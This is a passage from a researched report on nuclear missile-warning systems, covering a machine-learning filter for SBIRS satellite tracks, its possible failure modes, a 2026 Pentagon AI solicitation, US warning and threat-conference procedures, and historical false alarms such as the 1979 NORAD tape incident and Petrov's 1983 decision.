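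The 1,200-to-1 figure is therefore best read as the project team's description of the workload it wanted to reduce. The filter would not have prevented the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, which did not start with the sensors. It improves safety indirectly, by giving the crew more time to examine a doubtful track. Designers could also use the time saved to lower the detection threshold and catch dimmer missiles. The risk is more direct, because any real launch the filter hides will be missed unless another sensor or crew detects it.

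### Whether the filter is in service

The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, which ended in March 2025. Reim also reported that it would enter use at the SBIRS ground stations in 2025. No public announcement confirms that this happened. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), a November commentary for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, still described the filter as software under development in 2024 that could help operators "if successful". This is weak evidence of a delay, since Agahi relied on the 2024 reporting.

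Other upgrades from the same period are easy to confuse with the filter. On 25 April 2025, the U.S. Space Force accepted new mobile ground stations for SBIRS, a separate programme. The FORGE data-processing software followed in September. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’*, an officer said that crews had much better data during Iran's October 2024 attack than during its April attack. Crews had upgraded their software between the attacks, but the filter was not due until the following year.

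The filter is therefore a funded project with one reported success in testing and no confirmed operational use. The Space Force may have introduced the filter without announcing it, delayed it, or moved the work into FORGE. Moving it to FORGE would require new testing, because Northrop Grumman trained the classifier on archived SBIRS tracks. If FORGE joins detections into tracks differently, the same missile could produce different features and a different score.

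### How a trained classifier can fail

No independent test of a classifier on missile-warning data is public, so the likely failures have to be inferred from how such programs work and the few details the developers have given.

The archive contains many missile launches but no nuclear attack. Most of the recent examples are probably shorter-range missiles from regional wars. Intercontinental missiles appear only in tests, usually one at a time and from familiar places. If location is among the features, the program could learn to associate real missiles with known test sites, and might then score a launch from an unfamiliar stretch of ocean too low. In a large salvo, tracking software can mistakenly join detections from two nearby missiles into one track with impossible turns, which the classifier might reject as noise. The archive does now include some large salvos, such as Iran's attacks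 on Israel in 2024.

New missiles are a known weakness. Stengel said that when countries modify weapons or introduce new ones, developers must add them to the classifier's training. Until then, it can classify a new missile only by its resemblance to older ones. Engineers can simulate launches in advance, but the simulation will be only as good as their information about the missile. A sensible safeguard would be a separate check that sends any track unlike the training data to a person, whatever its score.

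Changes to the sensors can cause errors even when the missiles stay the same. Stengel said that as sensors become more sensitive, they produce more false tracks. Satellites in low orbit will view missiles from closer range and from changing angles, so a classifier trained on data from satellites over the equator may not work on their data. A change in how crews use an existing satellite could have a similar effect. C4ISRNET reported that before Iran's attack on American forces in January 2020, operators at Buckley rearranged the coverage of their staring sensors to get the best view of the region. Observing one area more often gives a fuller record of each track than routine coverage does, so a classifier trained mostly on routine data could be less reliable in a crisis.

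Errors in the labels are harder to find. Sodders says operational data logs informed the algorithms. If the labels came from crews' decisions at the time, a real missile that a crew wrongly rejected would be labeled a false track in the archive. Training would teach the program to reject similar missiles, and a test with the same labels would count those rejections as correct. Missiles whose detections the earlier software never joined into a track would not be in the archive. Engineers can reduce the problem by checking labels against radar data, intelligence and news of launches.

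Confidence scores can mislead even when a classifier ranks tracks in the right order. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that nine in ten of the tracks it scores at 90 per cent are missiles. Training does not guarantee this. With 1,200 false tracks to each real one, a classifier that rejected everything would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so engineers often train on a more even mix. But if the classifier trained on equal numbers, a score of 90 per cent would correspond to a probability below 1 per cent at the 1,200-to-one ratio. Engineers can correct for a known change in the mix, but they do not know what the mix would be in a war.

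An adversary could also try to deceive the classifier by making a missile resemble a common false source, or by creating enough missile-like signals to persuade crews to raise the threshold. Secrecy gives some protection, because an attacker who cannot see the classifier's scores cannot easily find out which disguise works. A large rocket's heat is also hard to hide. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried this kind of deception.

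Automation does not always outperform people, so human performance is a useful standard for comparison. DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a profile of an operator in a mobile warning unit, credits her with beating an automated task every time and improving the speed and accuracy of missile reports. The promotional article does not identify the task or the number of trials, and the automation may not have involved machine learning. Still, it suggests that the Space Force should compare new software with its best operators as well as with older software.

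### The solicitation of September 2026

The Pentagon is now seeking software that would do much more than sort satellite tracks. Its office for buying commercial technology, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), asked companies to submit proposals by 24 September 2026. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* calls for AI that combines radar and other sensor data, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports. The software should identify space and missile threats, attribute them to particular actors or weapons, and issue alerts with confidence scores.

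DIU requires results within five seconds and would prefer two. The limit runs from when data reach the software to when the result is available to display or search, so it excludes the sensor's own delay and the time a person takes to decide. A five-second delay matters little to a human reader, even in a short attack. The Iranian missiles of January 2020, for example, were in the air for about six minutes. A few seconds matter more when one machine passes data to another, and DIU also wants the software to drive automated command-and-control workflows.

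The alerts could support an analyst who takes part in each decision, a person who supervises and can intervene, or an automated process. DIU does not say which decisions could be automatic, and the solicitation does not mention nuclear warning. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, discusses the solicitation in the context of missile defence, where operators must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. Missile defence software could still affect nuclear warning if the two shared data or displays, though nothing in the solicitation shows that they would.

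Several of the requirements address the weaknesses of trained classifiers. Companies must make the software's reasoning transparent, show where its data came from, and give the government documentation for evaluating the models and their training data. However, DIU lists the ability to validate performance against representative test cases as an advantage, not a requirement. It treats synthetic data and continuous retraining the same way. The solicitation sets no maximum rate of false alarms or missed events and no standard for calibration. Unless DIU adds stricter tests later, a company could therefore meet the five-second limit with confidence scores that are a poor guide to how often the alerts are right.

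Companies must show that their software works in an unclassified test environment. This makes it easier for new firms to compete, but the environment cannot fully reproduce classified warning data. DIU has not publicly announced an award. If it chooses a company and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon could give that company a production contract without another competition. The prototype tests may therefore be the main chance to compare the company's error rates with a rival's.

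## How operators and commanders check a warning

Before an American missile report reaches the president, an operator must release it, a warning centre must confirm it, and officers at several headquarters must judge whether it describes an attack. The most detailed public rules for the early steps cover theatre warning, the fast service for troops and allies overseas. They come from two Strategic Command documents, a 2011 instruction that Hayes quotes at length and a 2004 directive, *SD 523-2*. The procedures for strategic warning are in a separate, secret document. They probably resemble the theatre rules, since one control station serves both missions, but the exact steps may differ.

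### From the console to the warning centre

An operator who judges that a track is a missile releases a data message to the users. In peacetime this takes two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice. The same operator takes both actions, unlike under a two-person rule, which requires two people to act. The second action guards against an accidental press, but an operator who wrongly believes there is a missile will press the button again.

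In a crisis or war, the site commander may drop the second action. This can save only a few seconds per message, but these add up when many missiles arrive together. It also makes accidental releases more likely when crews are busy and tired. Because each site commander decides separately, two stations could follow different rules in the same crisis. The rule applies to theatre stations, and Hayes reports no equivalent for strategic warning.

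The station also reports by voice. It opens a conference call, identifies itself by call sign and tells listeners twice to stand by for a missile launch report. The speaker then states whether there has been one launch or several, the nearest country and, if the regional command wants them, the areas at risk. The speaker then polls the recipients, calling each in turn to check that the report has arrived. If a recipient doesn't answer, the speaker announces "Nothing Heard" and carries on, and staff normally try that recipient on another line. The instruction tells crews to expect silence from some users, particularly in real events, because they may have more urgent work.

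The station then hands the call to the Missile Warning Center in Cheyenne Mountain. Under the 2004 script, the center asks the other stations what they have detected. Each one concurs, gives only the details on which it differs, or says it has nothing to report. The center reads out a summary with the direction of flight and the earliest time of impact, then checks that the main regional sites have received it. It must also decide whether the data are real or false. Until it knows, it must give users a "worst case" and point out anything it knows to be wrong.

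The value of a second station's agreement depends on where its data comes from. In 2011, ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan received satellite data directly and processed it themselves. If faulty software in Colorado created a missile track, a station in Japan should not have shown the same track. But if sunlight caused a false detection by a satellite that both stations used, both could report the same false missile.

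If the data lines or the computers at Cheyenne Mountain fail, sensor crews can read their reports over the telephone in a set format. Hayes takes "walkers" to be roving officers and suggests that they may carry information between consoles during such a failure. This reading is doubtful because the 2004 directive's glossary includes "Slow Walker", which in infrared warning usually refers to an aircraft that satellites detect by its heat.

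### Cancelling and correcting a report

To withdraw a report, the station goes back on the call, repeats "Cancel" three times and identifies the launch it is withdrawing. The center asks the other stations to confirm that they are clear, reads out the cancellation and polls the recipients again. The second poll matters because anyone who heard the warning but missed the cancellation would still believe a missile was coming.

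The 2011 instruction recognises four reporting errors.

| Error | What has happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| False report | A station has released a report of an event that did not occur or did not meet the release criteria | Send a cancellation message immediately, then cancel by voice |
| Missed event ("mission failure") | An operator has not released a report of a missile that met the criteria | None listed |
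| Double release | One station has reported the same missile under two track numbers | Cancel one message, then report the valid missile by voice |
| Mistyped event | The final report puts the missile in the wrong class | Update the report, reopen the call and explain the cause in the daily report |

A missed event is the hardest error to correct, because an operator who has rejected a real track has no reason to look at it again. A report of the same missile from another station may reveal the mistake. Users can also request a search of recorded satellite data for a 30-minute period. The reply shows which satellites detected the event, how bright it was and whether it moved. Misidentifying the type of missile can matter as much as a false report, since commanders respond differently to different types.

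If a fault keeps generating false data, the station must stop sending it, even if that means switching off its transmissions. Users then depend on other stations to warn of real missiles until someone repairs the fault.

Exercises need separate precautions because stations use their operational equipment for them. Under the 2004 directive, a station warns the center 30 minutes and again five minutes before it introduces simulated missiles, and speakers begin each report with "exercise, exercise, exercise". Such labels can fail. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, mentions an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. (Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of nuclear alert policy.)

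### The threat conferences

National leaders learn of a serious warning through a threat conference, a scripted call in which duty officers and commanders assess it. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of conference in 1980, and theirs is still the fullest official description. The duty officers came from four command posts: NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland.

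| Conference in 1980 | Who joined | Question | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts | Could this threaten North America? | NORAD's commander dismissed the threat or moved to the next level |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | What is the threat, and which forces need protection now? | If the threat persisted, a missile attack conference |
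| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | How should the United States respond? | A presidential decision |

In the late 1970s, a NORAD assessment of medium or high confidence moved the call directly from a threat assessment conference to a missile attack conference. The National Military Command Center set up the conferences, but NORAD's judgement largely determined how far they escalated.

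Calling a conference can also cause military forces to move. During the false alarm of 3 June 1980, the Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, as it did for any such conference. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

The names in the table are historical. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) still used "Missile Display Conference". By 2004, a "Missile Event Conference" informed senior authorities of potentially threatening launches overseas and passed on regional commanders' assessments. The stations that had detected the missile did not take part, so any doubts they had could reach senior officers only through someone else. The 2011 instruction refers to "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences.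 Hays (2026) describes missile attack conferences followed by "execution conferences" that oversee the sending of nuclear orders, but cites a 1979 memorandum for the older names. The step-by-step structure has probably survived. The 2011 names are safer to use for the modern system, although they too may have changed.

Presidents can rehearse a missile attack conference. According to the National Security Archive, Jimmy Carter took part in a simulated one on 6 October 1977 and gave feedback on the procedure and the targeting options.

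### How the warning reaches the president

Blair reconstructed the timetable for a Russian missile attack. It is an expert's estimate, not an official schedule.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missile |
| 4 | NORAD and Strategic Command teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call his advisers |
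| 9 to 10 | Strategic Command's commander briefs the president on the threat and the response options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 17 | The president gives an order, if he decides to retaliate at once |
| 27 to 30 | The first warheads explode |

On this timetable, the president hears the options for retaliation before any radar has confirmed the attack. Dual phenomenology therefore comes too late to keep a false satellite warning from reaching him. It can still keep him from acting on one, but he has only two to seven minutes between radar confirmation and the last moment he can give an order.

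Other accounts fit this sequence. Hays writes that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, commanders in 1985 normally took no significant action until a second source had verified a satellite report, except when a single source gave early and "substantial" evidence. The article does not explain how much evidence that would take. The exception matters because a false alarm that shows a large attack may look more substantial than one that shows a small attack.

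The call may include fewer people than planned. The National Military Command Center may ask the secretary of defense for approval to notify the president. If the secretary is unavailable, the center can go directly to the president or to a White House contact such as the national security adviser, who was the last person in the chain during the false alarm of November 1979. Blair lists the chairman or vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs and ten other senior advisers and commanders who should be on the call, but some fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events. Those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

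The commander of Strategic Command is harder to do without. Defense One's *Is There Something Going On?* (2017) describes an aide interrupting General John Hyten, then the commander, eight minutes into a meeting with reporters. Hyten left for his operations centre while a North Korean missile flew over Japan.

Strategic Command's role has also grown in a way that Senators Hart and Goldwater advised against. They wanted to keep deciding whether the country was under attack separate from responding. The officials they consulted agreed, though there had been little formal study of the question. Under the 2011 instruction, NORAD still assesses attacks on North America. But Blair writes that Strategic Command has become more central to assessing attacks and notifying the president, and that its commander might even call the president's mobile phone. Giving one command both jobs saves time, but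 the president may then hear about an attack and receive a recommendation to retaliate from the same officer.

### Checks outside the normal data stream

Officers can ask a sensor site directly what it has detected. In 1985, NORAD's command director contacted sites around the world as soon as a launch report arrived, and operators of the coastal Pave Paws radars said how confident they were in their reports. A person at the radar may know about a fault or an unusual echo that the automatic message leaves out.

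Command posts can also compare NORAD's reports with data that have not passed through its computers. In 1980, the satellites and the Pave Paws radars sent data directly to all four command posts, whereas the other sensors reported only to NORAD. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had orders to alert the bomber crews on any indication of attack. After the June false alarms, in most cases he had to compare the two sets of data first. NORAD had been unable to see what it was sending to the other posts, and it added a display that showed this.

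Officers can also consider whether an attack makes political sense. The 2011 instruction defines strategic warning as notice, probably from intelligence, that hostilities may be imminent, and it can come minutes or days ahead. A report of a massive attack is less plausible when there is no crisis, but officers cannot dismiss it on that ground alone, since the system also exists to detect surprise attacks. A crisis can weaken several checks at once. It makes a false report easier to believe, site commanders may already have dropped the second release action, and some recipients may be too busy to answer a poll.

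### Launch notices and hotlines

Advance notice can explain a launch before any sensor detects it. In an agreement of 31 May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area, and the two countries exchange notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Russia inherited the Soviet obligations. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002, extends advance notice to space launches and to more than 140 states, but China, North Korea and Iran have not joined.

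A launch notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the screens. Norway's notice of a research rocket in 1995, for example, did not reach the Russian radar crew who detected the rocket. Operators also cannot use a notice to account for an extra missile or one that leaves its announced path.

The Russian-American channel has survived a severe breakdown in relations. When Russia suspended the New START arms treaty in February 2023, its foreign ministry said it would keep sending notices under the separate 1988 agreement. In November 2024, Russia gave Washington about 30 minutes' warning through the risk-reduction centres before it fired an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. The 1988 agreement did not require this, because the Oreshnik is intermediate-range. China gave the United States some notice of an intercontinental missile test over the Pacific in September 2024, although the two countries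 had no standing agreement to do so.

Hotlines let leaders or officials ask about an unannounced launch. Washington and Moscow have had a direct link since 1963, and in 1971 they promised to tell each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1976 they added an agreement on urgent "NUCFLASH" messages. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* was the first to publish its text. Washington and Beijing also have leadership and defense lines, but China declined a call from the US defense secretary during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

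The Russian-American notification channel probably still works in 2026. It is less clear whether anyone would use a hotline in time. In November 2024, the Kremlin's spokesman said that a secure line between the two presidents existed but was not in use. Even a prompt denial could not prove that a warning was false, since a real attacker would also deny attacking. A denial would be most useful alongside evidence of a technical fault.

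### Russian and Chinese procedure

Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase that connects them to the nuclear command system. The country's 2024 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use after "reliable" information that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russia or its allies. It does not define "reliable" or say whether satellites and radars must both detect the missiles. Both countries leave the final decision to political leaders, but the Russian doctrine does not include polling and cancellation scripts like the American ones.

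The Chinese procedure is harder to reconstruct. A 2020 Chinese military textbook treats rapid response and high alert as necessary for land-based missiles but hardly mentions false alarms, according to Richter and Tom. They also cite Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, who argued in 2024 that higher nuclear readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely. Neither source shows who confirms a Chinese warning, what a duty officer must ask, or how someone cancels a mistaken report.

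Hayes argues that nuclear-armed states should share their warning procedures with one another, because they lack even a common vocabulary for discussing a mistaken alert. Governments have some reason to keep these procedures secret, since an attacker who knew which stations confirm a report could try to deceive or disable them. But governments could exchange definitions and cancellation phrases without revealing where the stations are or how sensitive their sensors are.

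## Recorded false alarms, by the stage at which they arose

In early 1978, after Jimmy Carter visited the Pentagon's command centre, his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a short history of American false alarms. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) counted seven since the first large missile-warning radars began operating in 1960, the most recent in December 1976. Each time, NORAD reported "no" confidence that an attack was under way.

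Between October 1979 and June 1980, the system produced at least seven more false alarms. Part of the increase is due to incomplete earlier records. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or communications fault sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, and that nobody had recorded these incidents before June 1980. At that rate there would have been dozens by 1978, so the earlier total must omit most of them. NORAD had also brought a new computer system, the 427M, into service in 1979, and tests and faults in that system caused most of the later alarms.

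### Signals that misled the sensors

One of the earliest false alarms occurred in October 1960, when a new radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and the system reported a missile attack. The radar measured distance by timing the return of each pulse. A pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and come back, and by then the radar had sent out many more. The computer matched the echo to a more recent pulse, so the moon appeared to be an object a few thousand kilometres away.

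In the usual account, the display in Colorado showed the highest level of threat, and NORAD's deputy commander, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader was. Nikita Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made an attack on the United States hard to believe. Later retellings add that the computer rated the attack 99.9 per cent certain. This could be true even though NORAD's stated confidence was "no", because officers, not the computer, decided that rating. The National Security Archive says only that people quickly understood that the report was false, and mentions no reaction by the forces. Engineers later changed the system to reject echoes from the moon.

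On 23 May 1967, a burst of solar radio noise swamped warning radars of the same kind in Greenland, Alaska and England. Commanders suspected Soviet jamming, which they might have treated as the opening of an attack. *The May 1967 Great Storm and Radio Disruption Event* (Knipp and colleagues, 2016) reconstructs the episode from documents and retired officers' memories. According to the paper, the Air Force was preparing extra aircraft for launch when NORAD's solar forecasters explained that the sun had just produced a huge flare. All three radars had been in sunlight, and the interference faded as the burst did. The Air Force later invested more in solar forecasting. No radar had reported a missile, so this was not strictly a false alarm, but it nearly had the same effect.

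Space debris caused the alarm of 3 October 1979. William Odom, an army colonel and Brzezinski's military assistant, described the conference call that woke him at four that morning in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the rules, the duty officer should have opened a higher-level call that included Brzezinski, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Officers considered this but kept to a threat assessment conference. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom as saying he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

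The object was a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Such an object's path meets the Earth, so software that only projects the path forward will predict an impact, as it would for a missile. Operators must trace the path backwards or find the object in the satellite catalogue to tell it apart from a missile.

The Soviet exercise near the Kuril Islands in March 1980 caused alarm because of where one of its four missiles might land. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the area at risk included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes.

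### Petrov and the sunlit clouds

The best-known Soviet alarm began shortly after midnight, Moscow time, on 26 September 1983. The Oko satellite system reported that the United States had launched one land-based missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the system's control centre south of Moscow. A siren sounded, a panel lit up with the word "launch", and the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Relations with Washington were already very bad, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board.

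Petrov telephoned his superiors and told them that the alarm was false. He later explained his reasoning in interviews, including some with the journalist David Hoffman, who tells the story in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Petrov expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate with almost everything it had. He also distrusted the system, which he knew well as an engineer and which he thought the authorities had rushed into service. The operators watching the satellite's optical picture could see no rocket plume, and ground radars had detected nothing.

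These reasons were not equally strong. Missiles from the United States would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon, so the lack of radar detections in the first minutes was weak evidence of a false alarm. The launch area lay near the line between day and night, where a plume would have been hard to see. The small number of missiles and Petrov's low opinion of the system were stronger reasons, but not conclusive ones. An attacker might fire a few missiles at command posts before the main strike. Petrov put the odds that the alarm was real at about fifty-fifty when he made his decision.

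The radars would have detected real missiles after roughly a quarter of an hour, but by then they still showed nothing. Investigators concluded that sunlight had happened to reflect off high clouds near an American missile base toward the satellite. Soviet engineers reportedly revised the software and added a second view from satellites over the equator. There is no public evidence that Soviet nuclear forces reacted.

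Popular accounts often say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, but Russia's mission to the United Nations rejected this in 2006, when an American organisation honoured him. It said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could have decided to use nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single system, without confirmation from radars and other sources. If that rule held and Petrov had reported that the attack was real, his report would have gone to the General Staff, and radar data would have contradicted it before anyone could order a launch.

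The danger may have been greater because the radar evidence would have come late. Soviet leaders would have spent about half the missiles' flight time believing that their specialists had confirmed an attack, and they might have ordered preparations that American sensors could detect. Russia also had an interest in describing its controls as sound. No released Soviet document records what senior officers knew or did that night, and the details come largely from Petrov's memory. The safest conclusion is that he stopped a false warning from gaining credibility, but it is unknown whether anyone above him would have acted on it.

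### Exercise data at NORAD

Test data that resembles a real attack is useful for training crews and checking computers, but it is dangerous if it reaches an operational display. This happened on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when a radar post at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. According to *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, operators were running a test tape of such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Officers learned the report was false when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion.

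On 9 November 1979, a much larger test reached every main command post. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded to the president a top-secret explanation from Harold Brown, the secretary of defense. A simulated attack had entered NORAD's live warning display, which showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The National Security Archive gives a total of 1,400 ballistic missiles, which may include land-based ones. The computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference.

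According to Brown, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon compared NORAD's display with their direct sensor data and noticed contradictions in less than a minute. The infrared satellites and the radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. NORAD's own staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute, and the conference judged the attack spurious within six minutes of the first alarm.

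By then some aircraft were already moving. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president or the secretary of defense on board. Accounts disagree about the nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown's version is probably the better one because, although he wanted to reassure the president, he was writing within two weeks of the event and admitted the other launches. Bomber crews certainly started their engines the following June,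 and later writers may have misdated that detail to November.

According to the National Security Archive, staff were using simulation software to test the 427M computers when the simulated attack somehow crossed into the regular display. Newspapers reported that someone at NORAD had loaded the wrong tape, which the Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later said that the exact failure could not be reproduced, and in March 1980 he was still unsure whether to blame a person, a computer or both.

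Carter wrote by hand in reply to Brown, "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately," according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, a collection of State Department and White House records. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, complained that it was impossible to tell from Brown's memorandum what had happened.

Leonid Brezhnev also protested, writing privately to Carter on 14 November that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by press reports that American leaders had not known about it. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviet worry was reasonable and objected to what he saw as complacency in Washington about false alerts. The harder line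 prevailed, and in its December reply the US government called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that US forces were under reliable control.

Brown had assured Carter that such an incident could not happen again, because nobody would connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone first. Less than four months later, test data twice entered the system as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, the computer of a new California radar, not yet in service, processed a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. On 6 March, someone set a switch wrongly during a test at a satellite ground station in Australia. The accounts in the file differ on whether the operator made the mistake or had followed a wrong order from Buckley.

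The precautions made the false reports harmless, though they did not prevent them. Staff had told all participants about the second test 72 hours beforehand and kept a voice line open throughout, so the participants recognised the error at once. No forces moved in either case.

Testing on a separate computer was a stronger remedy. NORAD had asked for one before the November alarm, but the request failed for lack of money. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that the Air Force then spent $16 million on a test centre in Colorado Springs, away from the live computers in Cheyenne Mountain. The centre began operating in September 1980.

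### The failed chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so different command posts received different numbers.

A small false alert on 28 May was the first sign of trouble. At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. Staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched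 missiles.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes, because the satellites and radars showed no attack, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real one, and different posts were seeing different things. If the chip had sent every post the same slowly growing number, only the satellite and radar data would have shown that it was wrong.

The president's emergency aircraft taxied to its take-off position, where the Pentagon's senior watch officer told the crew to stay. The Pacific command aircraft took off and stayed in the air for several hours after officers knew that the alarm was false. *The New York Times* reported that missile crews had gone on higher alert and that submarine crews had been told of the alarm. The Pentagon's fact sheet does not mention either claim.

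NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration for three days to find the fault. At 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, the fault recurred and again sent the false numbers to the other command posts. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) says that some bomber crews started their engines, but the president's aircraft did not move and officers did not escalate the matter to a threat assessment conference. GAO lists the event as such a conference, but the White House memorandum, written the same day, is the better evidence, and Hart and Goldwater also omit 6 June from their list of these conferences. NORAD had again used the live system for testing, the practice that had caused the November alarm.

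Even then, the diagnosis was partly an inference. Several laboratories tested the chip and its socket, ruled out tarnish on the pins and still concluded that the chip was the cause. But in July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

NORAD changed the line-check messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings with blank numbers. It also added an alarm that sounded whenever a real missile message went out, and required its commander to release every outgoing warning. Programmers added a cyclic redundancy check, a short code calculated from the contents of a message and sent with it. The receiving computer repeats the calculation, and the codes do not match if the message has changed on the way. The check works only if the sender calculates the code before the fault occurs, because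 a code calculated after the chip had written its 2s would have matched the false message.

The command centres also kept a special secure telephone link, known as Voice Tell, in operation until a review of the whole system was complete. According to a White House fact sheet published by the National Security Archive, the link was meant to let staff override false computer warnings immediately.

There was less agreement on the deeper cause. Hart and Goldwater blamed slow federal rules for buying computers, which also covered payroll machines. GAO found no link between those rules and the false alarms. It attributed the alarms to poor test procedures and weak software checks. It blamed the 427M's wider troubles on divided management and unsuitable standard-issue computers. Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, thought the military should not investigate itself and urged the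 White House to set up an outside commission.

### How dangerous the American alarms were

One story from this period is hard to date. Robert Gates, who served on Brzezinski's staff and later became secretary of defense, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked him to make sure Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. Odom called back and said there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to strike back. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time and said the other warning systems had detected nothing.

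The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates these calls to 9 November 1979, which fits Gates's explanation that an exercise tape caused the alarm. Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The time of the calls fits June better, because the first false display that day appeared at 2:26 a.m., while some accounts put the November alarm at 8:50 a.m. The figure of 2,200 also looks like the output of a chip that wrote 2s. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him and may have merged the two events. If the calls came in June, the warning almost reached the president during that alarm, not the November one.

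Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war. They considered it prudent to start the bombers' engines, since crews had very little time to escape an attack and many more steps were required before a nuclear mission. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, because sending up a command aircraft over a computer fault is a premature reaction but still far from a decision to launch missiles.

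Brown relied on what he called human safeguards. He warned Carter to expect another false alert some day, but said there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Sagan objects that the same alarms could have gone worse during a crisis, for example, or at the same moment as a real Soviet missile test. Bruce Blair thought that American planners weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation when, in the late 1970s, they added an option to launch while under attack. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 came in a period of poor relations but not during a military confrontation, so they are not conclusive evidence of how officers would have behaved in one.

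A false alarm can also frighten the other side. In June 1980, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own screens and respond in kind. One official would not rule it out and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

Hart and Goldwater also raised the opposite danger, that a real attack might be missed. They noticed "an air of confusion" in the command posts after staff had realised that the data were false, and asked whether the same people could have recognised a real attack that began during that confusion. Crews may be slow to believe a warning that comes just after they have dismissed another.

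### The Norwegian rocket

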